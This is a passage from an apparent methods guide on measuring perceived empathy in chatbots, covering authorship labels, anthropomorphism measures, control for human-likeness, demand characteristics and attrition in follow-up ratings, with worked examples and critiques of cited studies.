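A study meant to predict how users will feel should give participants the same information about who wrote the response that users will have. In the medical study, ChatGPT's answers scored 3.65 when people thought a physician had written them. A clinic that truthfully presented the same answers as a chatbot's should expect a score closer to 3.30. Ruben and colleagues consider it an ethical duty to tell patients about AI involvement, even though doing so may lower ratings. A test should also use the exact wording patients will see, because "written by AI" and "drafted by AI and checked by your doctor" describe different things, even if readers don't always treat them differently.

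The full 2×2 design requires researchers to mislead half of the participants. With online volunteers, they can explain the deception afterwards, but telling someone in a crisis that a chatbot is a counselor would be very hard to justify. Comparing unlabeled texts with truthfully labeled ones, as Ovsyannikova and colleagues did, avoids false statements. It can also show how much the label lowers ratings of AI text and how much it raises ratings of human text. A 2×2 design without unlabeled texts can't separate these two effects.

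A report on a 2×2 study should give all four means and the number of people in each group before and after exclusions. It should state the content difference and the label difference in points on the scale, and give the interaction with a confidence interval, because a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the interaction is zero. The analysis should also allow for differences among texts as well as among readers, as Festor and colleagues' models did. Otherwise, the effect of a few unusually good or bad replies could be mistaken for a general difference between chatbots and people.

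## Testing whether the scale only measures human-likeness

Even when users know they are talking with an AI, one chatbot can seem more human than another. Suppose the company's version B introduces itself by a first name, uses emoji and says it feels for the user, while version A does none of this. If B scores higher on perceived empathy, its users may have felt better understood, or they may only have found B more like a person. The company can't tell which from PETS scores alone, because those scores may overlap heavily with ratings of human-likeness.

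### A habit, a design and an impression

Researchers use the word "anthropomorphism" for three things that need separate measures: a user's tendency to see things as human-like, the human-like features of a design, and how human-like a particular system seems to a particular person.

The habit is a general tendency to see human traits in things that aren't human. Researchers often measure it with the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ). The version in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) includes questions about how much a television set experiences emotions and how much the average computer has a mind of its own. This tendency poorly predicts how someone will see a particular chatbot. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), IDAQ scores correlated at only about 0.2 with the feeling that a chatbot was socially present, and accounted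 for about 4 percent of the variation in that feeling.

Other user traits may matter more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) recorded 29 participant characteristics on the first day and asked participants over the next three weeks how human-like they found a companion chatbot. Their desire for social connection and general views of AI were among the best predictors of their answers.

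Researchers study a chatbot's design by varying its cues and keeping everything else the same. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 244 people label images with a chatbot that combined GPT-4 with prewritten text and later apologized for its mistakes. They named it either "Jamie" or "AI-Bot-002", gave it a matching picture, and had it respond with or without emotional language and with or without emoji. On a seven-point scale of perceived human-likeness, emotional language added 1.44 points, emoji 0.45 and the human identity 0.43.

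Many researchers measure how human-like a system seems with the Godspeed items, on which people place it between opposites such as "machine-like" and "human-like". *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) uses Godspeed for this impression and a separate scale, the IDAQ, for people's general habit of seeing nonhuman things as human-like. Mind-perception items are an alternative to Godspeed and measure what people think a system can do or feel.

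| What varies | Measure | Example | Overlap with empathy scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's tendency | IDAQ | Does a television set experience emotions? | Small, since the items aren't about the chatbot |
| Cues in the design | An experiment that changes them | "Jamie" or "AI-Bot-002" | A claimed feeling is both a human-like cue and an expression of empathy |
| Perceived human-likeness | Godspeed | Machine-like or human-like | Depends on which items researchers add |
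| Perceived mind | Mind-perception items | Can it experience pain or pleasure? | Close to items about expressing or sharing emotions |

Human-likeness and empathy scales overlap partly because some of their items are worded similarly. Li and colleagues' human-likeness scale includes the ability to experience emotions, which is close to the PETS item "The system expressed emotions". *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) counts empathy among its ten signs of anthropomorphism. Any human-likeness scale that includes such items will correlate with an empathy scale, whatever users think.

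The measures can also produce very different results for the same kind of system. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) showed 975 Americans short descriptions and pictures of 26 entities, from a plate to an adult human. They rated ChatGPT's capacity for pain and pleasure about as low as a rock's. But in the first experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 75 percent of 1,100 people in ten countries rated GPT-4o as conscious after talking with it for about four minutes.

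The samples and questions differed, and people may judge a chatbot more strictly after comparing it with a toddler than after chatting with it. When the same 1,100 people described in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. They wrote about the flow of the conversation (32 percent), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24 percent) and how fast it replied (23 percent). Many people will apparently agree that a chatbot is "conscious" when they see the word on a form, even though they hadn't been thinking about consciousness.

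### Can users tell empathy and human-likeness apart?

A survey by Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, suggests that users can't separate a chatbot's empathy from its human-likeness. It questioned 1,343 people in seven countries who had used chatbots for emotional support, with separate items for cognitive empathy (understanding a feeling), affective empathy (sharing it) and anthropomorphism. In a factor analysis, all three sets of items loaded on one factor, which the researchers named "Humanlikeness".

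Users may see a difference that the study did not detect. Respondents rated AI chatbots in general rather than one named system, so anyone with a high opinion of chatbots could have agreed with every item. The confirmatory analysis then started from the merged factor. Amat-Lefort and colleagues say they ran it on 672 people left out of the first analysis, but the published error of 0.048 matches a sample of all 1,343. With 672 people, the same test statistic would give an error of about 0.068. The confirmatory analysis therefore seems to have reused the answers that led to the merger.

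A survey also can't show what would happen if a chatbot became more empathic without becoming more human-like. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*. They had 115 people, mostly students, talk with Google's Gemini 2.0 and changed the model's instructions during the session. The instructions varied warmth and competence for 58 participants and the two kinds of empathy for the other 57. The table shows how much average ratings on a seven-point scale rose between the lowest and highest levels.

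| Instruction varied | Human-likeness | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.68 | 0.60 |
| Competence | Not reliable | 1.02 | 0.45 | 2.31 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.90 | Not reliable |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.31 | Not reliable | 0.50 |

The results for competence are the best evidence that empathy ratings measure more than human-likeness. A more competent chatbot seemed more empathic, especially at understanding, but not reliably more human. It is less certain that the higher ratings reflect empathy, because a halo effect could also produce them. The ratings also didn't distinguish well between cognitive and affective empathy. Ratings of cognitive empathy rose slightly more when the researchers increased the chatbot's affective empathy than when they increased its cognitive empathy.

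### When to control for human-likeness

When a scale overlaps with human-likeness, researchers often "control for" human-likeness by comparing users who gave the AI the same human-likeness score. Whether that helps depends on what causes what. In these diagrams, an arrow means "influences".

| Role of human-likeness | Diagram |
|---|---|
| Confounder | version used ← tendency to anthropomorphize → perceived empathy |
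| Mediator | version used → perceived human-likeness → perceived empathy |
| Part of the construct | perceived empathy = feeling understood + feeling supported + sensing a shared emotion |

A confounder influences both variables a researcher wants to relate. Suppose users choose their own version. People who readily see machines as human may prefer the chatty version B, and they may also rate any chatbot as empathic. B would score higher even if both versions had the same effect on any given user. Comparing users with the same tendency removes this error. Random assignment also removes it, because the tendency can no longer influence who gets B.

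Perceived human-likeness may be a mediator, which is a step between cause and effect. If the company assigns the versions at random, B may seem more empathic because it seems more human. Comparing only users who found A and B equally human would then remove part of the effect the company is trying to measure.

The arithmetic is the same in both cases. In this invented example, using version B correlates at 0.30 with perceived empathy and at 0.40 with a measure of human-likeness, and that measure correlates at 0.60 with perceived empathy. The partial correlation between version and empathy, with human-likeness held constant, is

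(0.30 − 0.40 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.40²) × (1 − 0.60²)) = 0.06 / 0.73 ≈ 0.08

If users chose their version and the company had measured their general tendency beforehand, 0.08 is the better estimate, and B makes users feel hardly more understood than A does. If the company assigned the versions at random and measured perceived human-likeness after the chat, B's effect is still 0.30, so reporting 0.08 would understate how much more understood B made users feel.

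The company also can't safely treat 0.08 as the part of the effect that doesn't depend on human-likeness. A user in a good mood may rate a chatbot as both more human and more empathic. Among users who gave their version the same high score for human-likeness, those with the plainer version A probably had some other reason for the score, such as a good mood, which would also raise their empathy ratings. The comparison would therefore understate B's effect on empathy ratings. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the company randomized which version each user got, not how human the user found it.

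If human-likeness is part of the construct, controlling for it removes some of what the scale is meant to measure. For example, someone who thinks empathy includes sharing a feeling will want an empathy scale to include an item on whether the chatbot seemed to do this. If the human-likeness scale has almost the same item, adjusting for human-likeness removes some of the empathy that the first scale was measuring. The company therefore has to decide what the construct includes before it looks at the correlations.

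A scale can still be valid if human-likeness raises its scores, because people may feel better understood by a chatbot that seems human, and a good scale should record that. The scale fails if its scores rise with human-likeness even when users don't feel better understood.

### Human-like design in different countries

In their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's design. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, to chat with GPT-4o about everyday topics in their own language. Everyone knew it was an AI. Some of the more human-like versions had a human name and icon, wrote informally and varied their response speed. Others expressed warmth, empathy and interest in the user, and the rest combined both sets of features.

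Compared with the plainest design, the combination raised ratings on the "humanlike" item by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Each of its two parts alone raised them by about 0.2 points. Ratings of competence, intelligence and consciousness did not reliably change.

Engagement was also higher with the most human-like chatbot, to which people sent 0.25 standard deviations more messages. That chatbot also wrote more, so users may partly have been responding to its longer messages.

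Participants did not trust the chatbot noticeably more when it was more human-like. The researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The amount tripled on the way, and the chatbot decided how much to return. Participants sent practically the same amount to the most and least human-like versions, and the researchers could rule out an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more. But they had told participants that the AI's goal was to maximize its own points, which is a good reason not to trust even a charming chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about whether users would confide in one.

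According to the paper's abstract, human-like design reliably raised perceived human-likeness in all six countries, but the full combination had a statistically significant effect only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. This doesn't show that people in Egypt, India and Japan responded differently. With about 100 people per design in each country, an effect of 0.39 points in every country would be statistically significant in only about four of the six on average.

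Brazilians who used more human-like versions of the chatbot were more inclined to use it again, saw it more as a friend and reported more trust. In Japan, people reported less of all three when the chatbot had the human-like appearance and style without the added warmth. The researchers call these analyses exploratory. Their country comparisons include 108 estimates (six outcomes, six countries and three designs), and about five would look significant by chance alone. The Japanese result is worth testing again but doesn't justify redesigning a product for Japan.

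In the first experiment, people in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria gave GPT-4o an average of 3.98 for human-likeness, while people in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States gave it 3.29. This gap is nearly twice the effect of the full redesign. If the company tested version A in Brazil and version B in Germany, A could easily score higher even if B were more human-like.

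The gap might reflect how people use rating scales, what they expect from chatbots or what they chose to talk about. The company should therefore randomly assign users to A or B in every country and compare the two versions within each country. If it wants to claim that B works better in Brazil than in Germany, it has to test the difference between the two effects directly, because a significant result in one country and a nonsignificant one in the other doesn't show that the effects differ.

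### When claimed feelings seem fake

More human-like expression can also count against a chatbot. In *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, Seitz (2024) asked 355 people to imagine having chest pain and describe their symptoms to a scripted medical chatbot. The conversations differed only in a few added phrases. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 on warmth and on authenticity, for instance whether it was pretending to be something it was not.

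| Type of reply | Example | Warmth | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 4.22 | 5.45 |
| Feeling with the user | "I can empathize well with your situation now" | 4.91 | 4.42 |
| Feeling for the user | "I am sorry to hear that" | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Offering help | "I will give my best to help you" | 4.78 | 4.90 |

Every kind of empathic phrase made the chatbot seem warmer but less authentic, and it seemed least authentic when it claimed to share the user's feelings. People who found a chatbot warmer or more authentic also tended to trust it more, so the gain in warmth and the loss of authenticity roughly canceled out. People trusted the empathic chatbots no more than the neutral one and were no more willing to use them.

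In a second experiment, Seitz gave the chatbot the name Jan and a photo of a male doctor. In a small pretest, this raised ratings of how much the chatbot seemed like a person from 2.18 to 5.33. But average warmth was only 0.18 points higher than in the first experiment, and authenticity was 0.28 points lower. These comparisons are rough because the two experiments had different participants, but a warmth scale that only measured human-likeness should have changed far more. Claimed feelings also still lowered authenticity when the chatbot had a name and photo.

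In a third experiment, people watched a video of a chat with a human doctor, and the same phrases did not make the doctor seem less authentic. Seitz concludes that people find such phrases fake from a chatbot because they don't believe it can feel. But watching someone else's chat differs from having one, so a stronger test would use the same kind of chat and vary only whether the doctor is labeled a human or a chatbot.

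Not everyone reacts this way. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two conversations, written with GPT-4.5, in which a student felt ignored by classmates. The chatbot said it cared and was proud of the student in one conversation, and pointed out that AI has no feelings in the other. Participants rated the caring chatbot as more human-like (4.03 against 3.30 out of 5), emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83) and more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64).

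A chatbot can score higher on the PETS item "The system expressed emotions" because of a sentence that also makes it seem fake. A company should therefore measure authenticity separately, with its own users.

### A test the company could run

The experiment with young readers also shows why human-like cues and supportive content need to vary separately. Kim and colleagues matched the conversations for length and general advice and report no significant difference in helpfulness. But the averages were 4.29 and 3.88, and the published standard deviations imply that this difference would be clearly significant in a simple paired comparison. The published test adjusted for background characteristics, which may explain why it was not significant there. The caring chatbot also told the student "Your ideas matter so much", while the other cited research on teamwork, so readers may have responded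 to the encouragement as well as to the human-like style.

The company can avoid this by building four chatbots from the same model. Two only provide information, and two follow the user's situation closely, acknowledge feelings and ask useful questions. Within each pair, one has a name, emoji and a chatty style, and the other has none of these. The supportive chatbot without these features might tell Ruth, "Failing twice and telling nobody sounds lonely. Who at home would be easiest to tell?" The human-like but unsupportive one might write, "Hey, Alex here! Resit dates are on the university website", with a smiling emoji. Claims to have feelings are best tested separately, because they are both a human-like cue and a form of empathy.

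Participants fill in the IDAQ and answer questions about their desire for connection, their views of AI and any companion chatbot they already use before they see a chatbot, because the conversation could influence their answers. The company then assigns the four versions at random. The earlier answers can make the estimates more precise and show whether people with a strong tendency to anthropomorphize respond more to the cues. After the chat, participants rate perceived empathy, human-likeness and authenticity. Observers who haven't seen the ratings check the transcripts, because a chatbot instructed to be chatty may also become more supportive.

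If the scale measures perceived empathy, the supportive content should raise scores even without a name or emoji. It should also affect empathy ratings more than human-likeness ratings, while the name and emoji should affect human-likeness ratings more. If the name and emoji raise empathy scores about as much as the supportive content does, the company has little basis for saying that version B makes people feel better understood.

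The last check is the correlation between empathy and human-likeness scores, after removing items that belong to both scales. The company should calculate it separately for each version. As with alpha, combining ratings of a friendly robot and a notification app would inflate the correlation, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that users can't tell empathy from human-likeness.

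## Keeping participants from answering to please the study

Participants in the four-chatbot test could probably work out what the company hoped to see. They would tell a chatbot about a failed exam, read its reply that failing twice sounds lonely, and a minute later get a form with the statement "The response was empathetic". Someone who wanted to help might agree even if they hadn't felt understood.

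Demand characteristics are cues that suggest to participants what answer the researchers expect. Martin Orne, who coined the term, counted rumors about the research, the recruitment notice, the researcher's manner and the procedure itself among these cues in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962). He thought that most volunteers want a study to succeed and try to be a "good subject". When his team asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favor, they typically replied "Why?" Those who had first agreed to take part in an experiment typically replied "Where?" In another trial, participants received 2,000 sheets of random numbers, with 224 additions to do on each sheet. After five and a half hours, the researcher gave up waiting for them to stop. These trials were informal, with three or four people per group, so they illustrate how willing participants are but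 don't measure it.

### Other reasons for a high score

Pleasing the researchers is only one of several things that could raise Ruth's score.

| Process | What Ruth might do | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the study | Guess that the researchers want high scores and give them one | Vary what people hear about the hypothesis |
| Expectation | Read that the chatbot is caring and feel more cared for as a result | Vary the description of the chatbot |
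| Politeness | Spare the feelings of whoever is asking | Vary who asks |
| Careless agreement | Tick "agree" all the way down the page | Include statements that contradict each other |

Compliance and expectation are hard to separate, because guessing the hypothesis can change what a participant feels. In *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, Corneille and Lush (2023) distinguish between participants who fake a response, those who deliberately imagine the expected experience, and those who produce that experience without realizing it. Corneille and Lush describe an experiment in which people were asked whether samples of distilled water contained salt. In later interviews, about 30 percent said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt.

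If Ruth guesses that a chatbot is supposed to be comforting, that guess may actually make her feel comforted. Her score would accurately reflect the empathy she perceived. The company would still be wrong to credit the chatbot, because the feeling came partly from being in a study and might not occur when she uses the app at home.

Acquiescence is careless agreement with items, whatever the participant thinks the hypothesis is. PETS has no negatively worded items, so someone who agrees with everything looks the same as someone who found the system very empathic. Acquiescence is also more common in some countries than in others, which is another reason to compare versions within a country.

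### How a chatbot study reveals its hypothesis

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to an "empathic" or a "neutral" chatbot, have them discuss a personal problem with it for ten minutes, then immediately give them an empathy scale. The recruitment notice mentions emotional support, the empathic chatbot names a feeling in every message, and the scale uses the word "empathetic". People in the neutral group see the same items and may realize that their chatbot was supposed to lack something.

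The study's purpose is even clearer when each participant meets several versions. In the Gemini 2.0 experiment from the previous section, for example, Kadambi and colleagues had participants rate the chatbot's warmth, competence, human-likeness and empathy after every two exchanges. After the first set of questions, participants knew what to watch for, which could explain some of the rise in empathy ratings.

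Suh and colleagues were even more open about their topic. Before a conversation, they showed participants definitions of the seven dimensions of empathy and asked how much empathy they wanted. But they didn't reveal which of four AI systems each person had, and participants didn't know which one the researchers might expect to do best.

If all participants know that the study is about empathy, all scores may be too high, which makes a company's claim such as "our users rated us 5.7 out of 7" unreliable. The difference between versions A and B can still be valid, unless scores reach the top of the scale or participants can tell which version the company favors.

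### Do participants act on what they guess?

*Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) reports that many researchers who study computer use have worried little about demand, because they tend to think that computerized procedures are immune to some of the experimenter's influence and that demand mainly affects subjective measures. The paper's two experiments count against this view. In the first, people who were led to believe that they were evaluating a keyboard that had come out of research performed better and rated the experience more highly. The second was a thought experiment about a virtual reality illusion in which a virtual body feels like one's own. The design gave the hypothesis away, and participants gave answers that fit it even when they had not experienced the illusion.

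Neither result shows exactly what a chatbot researcher wants to know. The keyboard participants couldn't type better just by saying so, so they must have tried harder or gained confidence, and gaining confidence would be an expectation effect. The illusion experiment shows that people can work out the predicted answers, but not that people who go through the experience answer as they do because they have worked them out.

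*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who know a hypothesis act on it. The three preregistered experiments included 2,252 Americans from Prolific, a paid survey platform. In the first, people divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. In the second, they imagined being a vet who infects animals for medical research and decided whether to quit. In the third, they rated their warmth toward people who shared their politics, before and after seeing images that flashed by too quickly to have much effect. The researchers told one group to expect a higher response and another to expect a lower one.

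| Measure | Told "more" | Control | Told "less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the hypothesis was a large gift | 57% | 14% | 7% |
| Average gift | 35 cents | 32 cents | 31 cents |
| Thought the hypothesis was that people would quit | 85% | 61% | 32% |
| Quit the job | 58% | 55% | 53% |
| Thought the hypothesis was more warmth | 60% | 31% | 25% |
| Change in warmth (100-point scale) | 0.04 | 0.14 | −0.19 |

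The messages changed people's beliefs about the hypothesis a great deal, but neither message reliably changed responses relative to the control group in any experiment. Pooling the data, Woodley and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.20 standard deviations in either direction.

When comparing two chatbots, the relevant gap is the one between "more" and "less", because participants who guess the hypothesis might both raise version B's scores and lower version A's. In all three experiments, this gap was in the direction that demand effects would produce. Combining the published figures gives a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from just above zero to about 0.23. The effect is small, but "no evidence" is a little too strong a description.

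Other estimates are similar or somewhat larger. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) pushed people's answers up and down in 11 classic tasks, mostly economic games. The gap between the answers pushed up and those pushed down averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Coles, Wyatt and Frank combined 252 effects from 52 studies, most of which tested students in person. The average effect was 0.21 standard deviations in favor of the hypothesis. But the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.46 and 0.89, so the average is a poor guide to any particular chatbot experiment.

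### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that people can know a hypothesis without believing it. In the third experiment by Woodley and colleagues, between 65 and 75 percent of each group thought the flashing images would leave an average person's feelings unchanged. The keyboard participants, by contrast, had reason to expect a good keyboard. A user who reads that version B is a "research-based empathic assistant" similarly has reason to expect a good one, and may respond more than someone who only learns what the researchers predict.

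Demand effects probably also depend on the kind of question. People have fairly settled views about money, animals and their own political side, but many have none about how much a program cared about them. Woodley and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous tasks may be more open to demand effects.

Participants may also be more likely to answer to please the study when the cue is subtle. Orne suspected that participants who become fully aware of what a researcher expects "lean over backwards to be honest". In the first two online experiments, people read outright that the researchers expected them to give more or to quit. A chatbot that keeps saying "I hear you" is a subtler cue. Anonymous survey workers also have little reason to do a researcher a favor, whereas a company's volunteer testers may like the company and want its product to succeed.

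*When Reported Intentions Don't Match Behavior* (Ji, 2026) describes an experiment on messages about prediabetes in which 531 people were told the study's true persuasive purpose, a false purpose or no purpose. Being told the true purpose increased how strongly people said they intended to look for information, but not how much they actually looked. Empathy ratings resemble the stated intentions, because giving a higher rating takes no extra effort.

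If the company's seven-point ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, version B's lead of 0.4 points is 0.33 standard deviations. A demand effect of 0.12 standard deviations would account for 0.14 points of that lead, and the meta-analytic average of 0.21 would account for 0.25 points. Typical demand effects would probably not produce the whole lead, but they could produce more than half of it.

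### When the chatbot asks about itself

In the 2021 study by Darcy and colleagues, Woebot gave users every questionnaire, including the one about their bond with it, so users were telling Woebot whether they believed it liked them.

Participants might inflate their scores out of politeness when they rate a system on the system itself. You would probably be nicer about a book if its writers phoned to ask what you thought than if a stranger did, and Reeves and Nass (1996) reported that people treat computers the same way. In the first experiment in *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass et al., 1999), 30 people worked with a text-based computer, then evaluated it on the same computer, on paper or on another identical computer. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more kindly. The theory also predicts that polite answers vary less, which would make ceiling effects worse and real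 differences between versions harder to see.

It is uncertain whether this still happens. The experiment had only about ten people per group and took place when computers were much less familiar. It belongs to a larger theory, based on 1994 work by Nass and colleagues, that people treat computers as social actors. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, directly replicated the original study and found that people no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. She suggests that the theory may hold only for emerging technology. *One size fits all?* cites this result when reporting that people behaved less prosocially toward robots than toward humans.

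Chatbots might still be new enough for the theory to apply, and they give off many more social cues than a desktop computer did. For these reasons, *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts, but does not show, that the theory applies to them. There seems to be no direct replication of the politeness experiment with current chatbots. Without one, nobody can say how many tenths of a point Woebot's bond score gained because Woebot itself asked the questions.

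The company could run such a test itself by randomly assigning users, after the same conversation, to answer the items in the original chatbot, in a second chatbot with a different name or on a plain web page. If the scores agree, asking in the chat is harmless. Having a person ask would be a mistake, since Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to appease an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer.

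A separate form removes only politeness toward the chatbot. Users can still see the company's logo and guess which answers the company wants. Some will also ignore a link that takes them out of the app, and if satisfied users are more willing to follow it, the results will overrepresent them.

### Hiding the comparison

The easiest way to hide a hypothesis from participants is to show each person only one condition. In the relationship-advice experiment by Festor and colleagues, every rater saw human labels, AI labels or no labels throughout. Raters in the AI-label condition saw no human-labeled texts for comparison, so they could not easily tell that the label was what varied. This design needs a larger sample, because differences among raters no longer cancel out as they do when everyone rates every condition.

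Separate groups don't help much if one group gets an obviously inferior chatbot. Orne showed how cues about the expected result can affect participants' responses, using sensory deprivation, in which people spend hours with little to see or hear. His participants instead spent four hours in a well-lit room with a sandwich and no sensory restrictions. One group signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button. A control group of ten had no button and were told they were controls. The groups differed in the direction that real deprivation would predict on 13 of 14 measures, and 6 of those differences were significant at a lenient 10 percent level.

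A neutral chatbot that replies "Noted. Please continue." is like Orne's control group, because its users know that they aren't getting the real treatment. A credible active control is a chatbot that people also expect to help them. For Ruth, it might competently help her plan her revision without mentioning her feelings. After a few messages, the company should ask both groups how helpful they expect their chatbot to be. Corneille and Lush point out that groups with different expectations differ in more than the treatment.

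*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) used a good control in a small study of chatbots that coached people to exercise. Participants' median ratings of enjoyment and satisfaction were higher for the control, the version without empathy, so they were clearly not just giving the empathic version better marks. Some called the control "sympathetic and down-to-earth", though one said the conversation "felt very rote". But if the control also seems empathic, the study will underestimate how much supportive content matters compared with a chatbot that has none.

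Researchers can go further and invent a cover story, such as saying the study is about typing speed. *The AI that wasn't* (Collins, 2025) distinguishes withholding information, which most experiments require, from telling participants something untrue. Participants who discover a lie trust later studies less, and many online participants take part in a lot of studies. One participant had already told Orne, "Psychologists always lie!" For the company, an honest but general description such as "we are testing how people use our chatbot" is usually enough.

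### Estimating the demand that remains

After a study, researchers often ask participants what they thought it was about. Orne recommended starting with an open question, encouraging those who say "I don't know" to guess, and leaving specific questions until the end. He also warned of a "pact of ignorance", since participants know that admitting too much may disqualify them and researchers don't want to lose data. Corneille and Lush cite a 2008 experiment in which participants heard the hypothesis at the start, but none admitted knowing it when interviewed afterwards.

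The Perceived Awareness of the Research Hypothesis scale (PARH) is a quick way to ask whether participants guessed what a study was testing. They rate four statements from 1 to 7, including one that they had a good idea of what the researchers were testing (*Thought probes during prospective memory encoding*). Researchers take a mean below 4 to indicate that participants were unclear about the hypothesis and that demand effects don't explain the results.

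That rule is too lenient. If 40 percent of participants average 6 and the others average 2, the overall mean is 3.6, although two in five feel sure that they know the hypothesis. The scale also measures confidence, and a confident participant can be wrong. The memory study sensibly included an open question about its purpose. Even correct guesses don't prove that participants acted on them, as the experiments by Woodley and colleagues show. In Ji's study, however, PARH scores accounted for the effect of disclosure on stated intentions, and higher scores were associated with a weaker link between intention and action. The company should report the whole distribution and check whether the difference between A and B is larger among people with high scores. It shouldn't simply drop those people, because that could make the groups less comparable, just as dropping people who forget an author label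 can.

Orne also proposed describing the procedure to people who don't go through it and asking them to fill in the questionnaire as if they had. If people who have only read about versions A and B predict the 0.4-point difference, demand could explain it. But they could also predict it by correctly guessing which chatbot makes people feel understood, so Orne called the method an approximation rather than a proof.

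Deliberately adding demand gives a more direct estimate. Following the method of de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, the company tells half of each version's users that it expects higher ratings than usual and the other half that it expects lower ones. If these messages are at least as strong as the hints in the ordinary study, the undistorted average for each version lies between its two results. The difference between the versions then has these limits:

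lowest difference = B (told "lower") − A (told "higher")

highest difference = B (told "higher") − A (told "lower")

If B averages 5.5 and 5.3 under the two messages and A averages 5.1 and 4.9, the limits are 5.3 − 5.1 = 0.2 and 5.5 − 4.9 = 0.6, so demand alone would not explain B's lead. But even with 1,000 participants, 250 in each of the four groups, and a standard deviation of 1.2, the lower limit has a margin of error of about 0.21, which leaves some doubt. Stronger messages, such as "you will do us a favor if you give higher ratings", make it safer to assume that the ordinary hints were weaker, but they also widen the limits. Woodley and colleagues report that such messages shifted answers by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations in the economic games. If some people react to a blunt message by doing the opposite, the true value may lie outside the limits.

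In their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough and that researchers can use such limits when doubts remain. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) deliberately tried to produce false results by strongly signalling opposite desired answers to the two groups being compared. This never eliminated or reversed a real difference, but in large online samples it did create false ones. That is a realistic risk for a company with tens of thousands of users, because with so many ratings, a bias of a few hundredths of a point can produce a statistically significant difference between two equally empathic versions.

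## Measuring again after the novelty has passed

Even if demand explains none of version B's lead, part of the lead may be a novelty effect, a change in ratings or use that exists only because the system is new to the user. The people who gave the ratings had started using the chatbot only a few minutes earlier. The company can check for a novelty effect by asking again a month later, but if the average has changed, it has to work out why.

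### Why an average moves

Ruth's experience may have changed. In week 1 the chatbot asked which relative she would find easiest to tell, and she felt understood. By week 4 it has asked her some version of that question six times, and she no longer feels understood. A good scale should record that change.

Her standard may have changed instead, which quality-of-life researchers call response shift. In that case, the chatbot replies as well as ever, but Ruth has got used to good replies and now saves a 6 for exceptional ones. Standards can also drop, for example when someone learns how little a chatbot remembers and is then satisfied with less.

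Or Ruth may feel exactly as she did before, while people who disliked the chatbot have stopped answering.

| What changed | Average of everyone who answers | Scores of the same people | Their rating of a fixed sample conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' experience | Rises or falls | Rise or fall | Stays the same |
| Users' standards | Rises or falls | Rise or fall | Moves in the same direction |
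| Who answers | Usually rises | Stay the same | Stays the same |

The last column requires an extra step. At each measurement, the company also shows users the same short sample conversation between a chatbot and a stranger and asks them to rate it with the usual items. If Ruth's rating of her own chatbot drops from 6 to 5 and her rating of the sample drops from 5 to 4, her standard has probably risen. If she still gives the sample a 5, her own conversations have probably got worse. The check is imperfect because she may remember her earlier answer or get bored with the sample. Showing the sample to some users only in week 4 would show whether having seen it before affects the ratings.

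### A rising average when nobody changes their mind

Suppose 100 users rate a chatbot from 1 to 7 on how well it understands them. A month later, 60 of them rate it again, and each gives the same rating as before.

| Rating both times | Users in week 1 | Users in week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 40 |
| 4 | 30 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Average rating | 4.60 | 5.17 |

The average rises by 0.57 points because 15 of the 20 least satisfied users have left, but only 10 of the 50 most satisfied. The company might report that people feel better understood as they get to know the chatbot. Even if all 60 remaining users had lowered their ratings by 0.3 points, the average would still have risen, to 4.87.

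Comparing the 60 users' later ratings with their own earlier ones removes the illusion of change, since their average was 5.17 both times. But it can't show how the other 40 would have felt after a month. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem of missing ratings either, because if critics leave version B faster than version A, their departures raise B's average more.

The Wysa study by Beatty and colleagues had this problem on a large scale. Of the 1,205 users who completed the alliance questionnaire, only 226 completed it again three days later. The average rose from 3.64 among all 1,205 users to 3.75 among the 226. This difference was not reliable, although the paper's abstract says that scores improved over time. If those 226 had scored 3.75 from the start and the others about 3.61, the average would have risen by the same amount without anyone changing their opinion.

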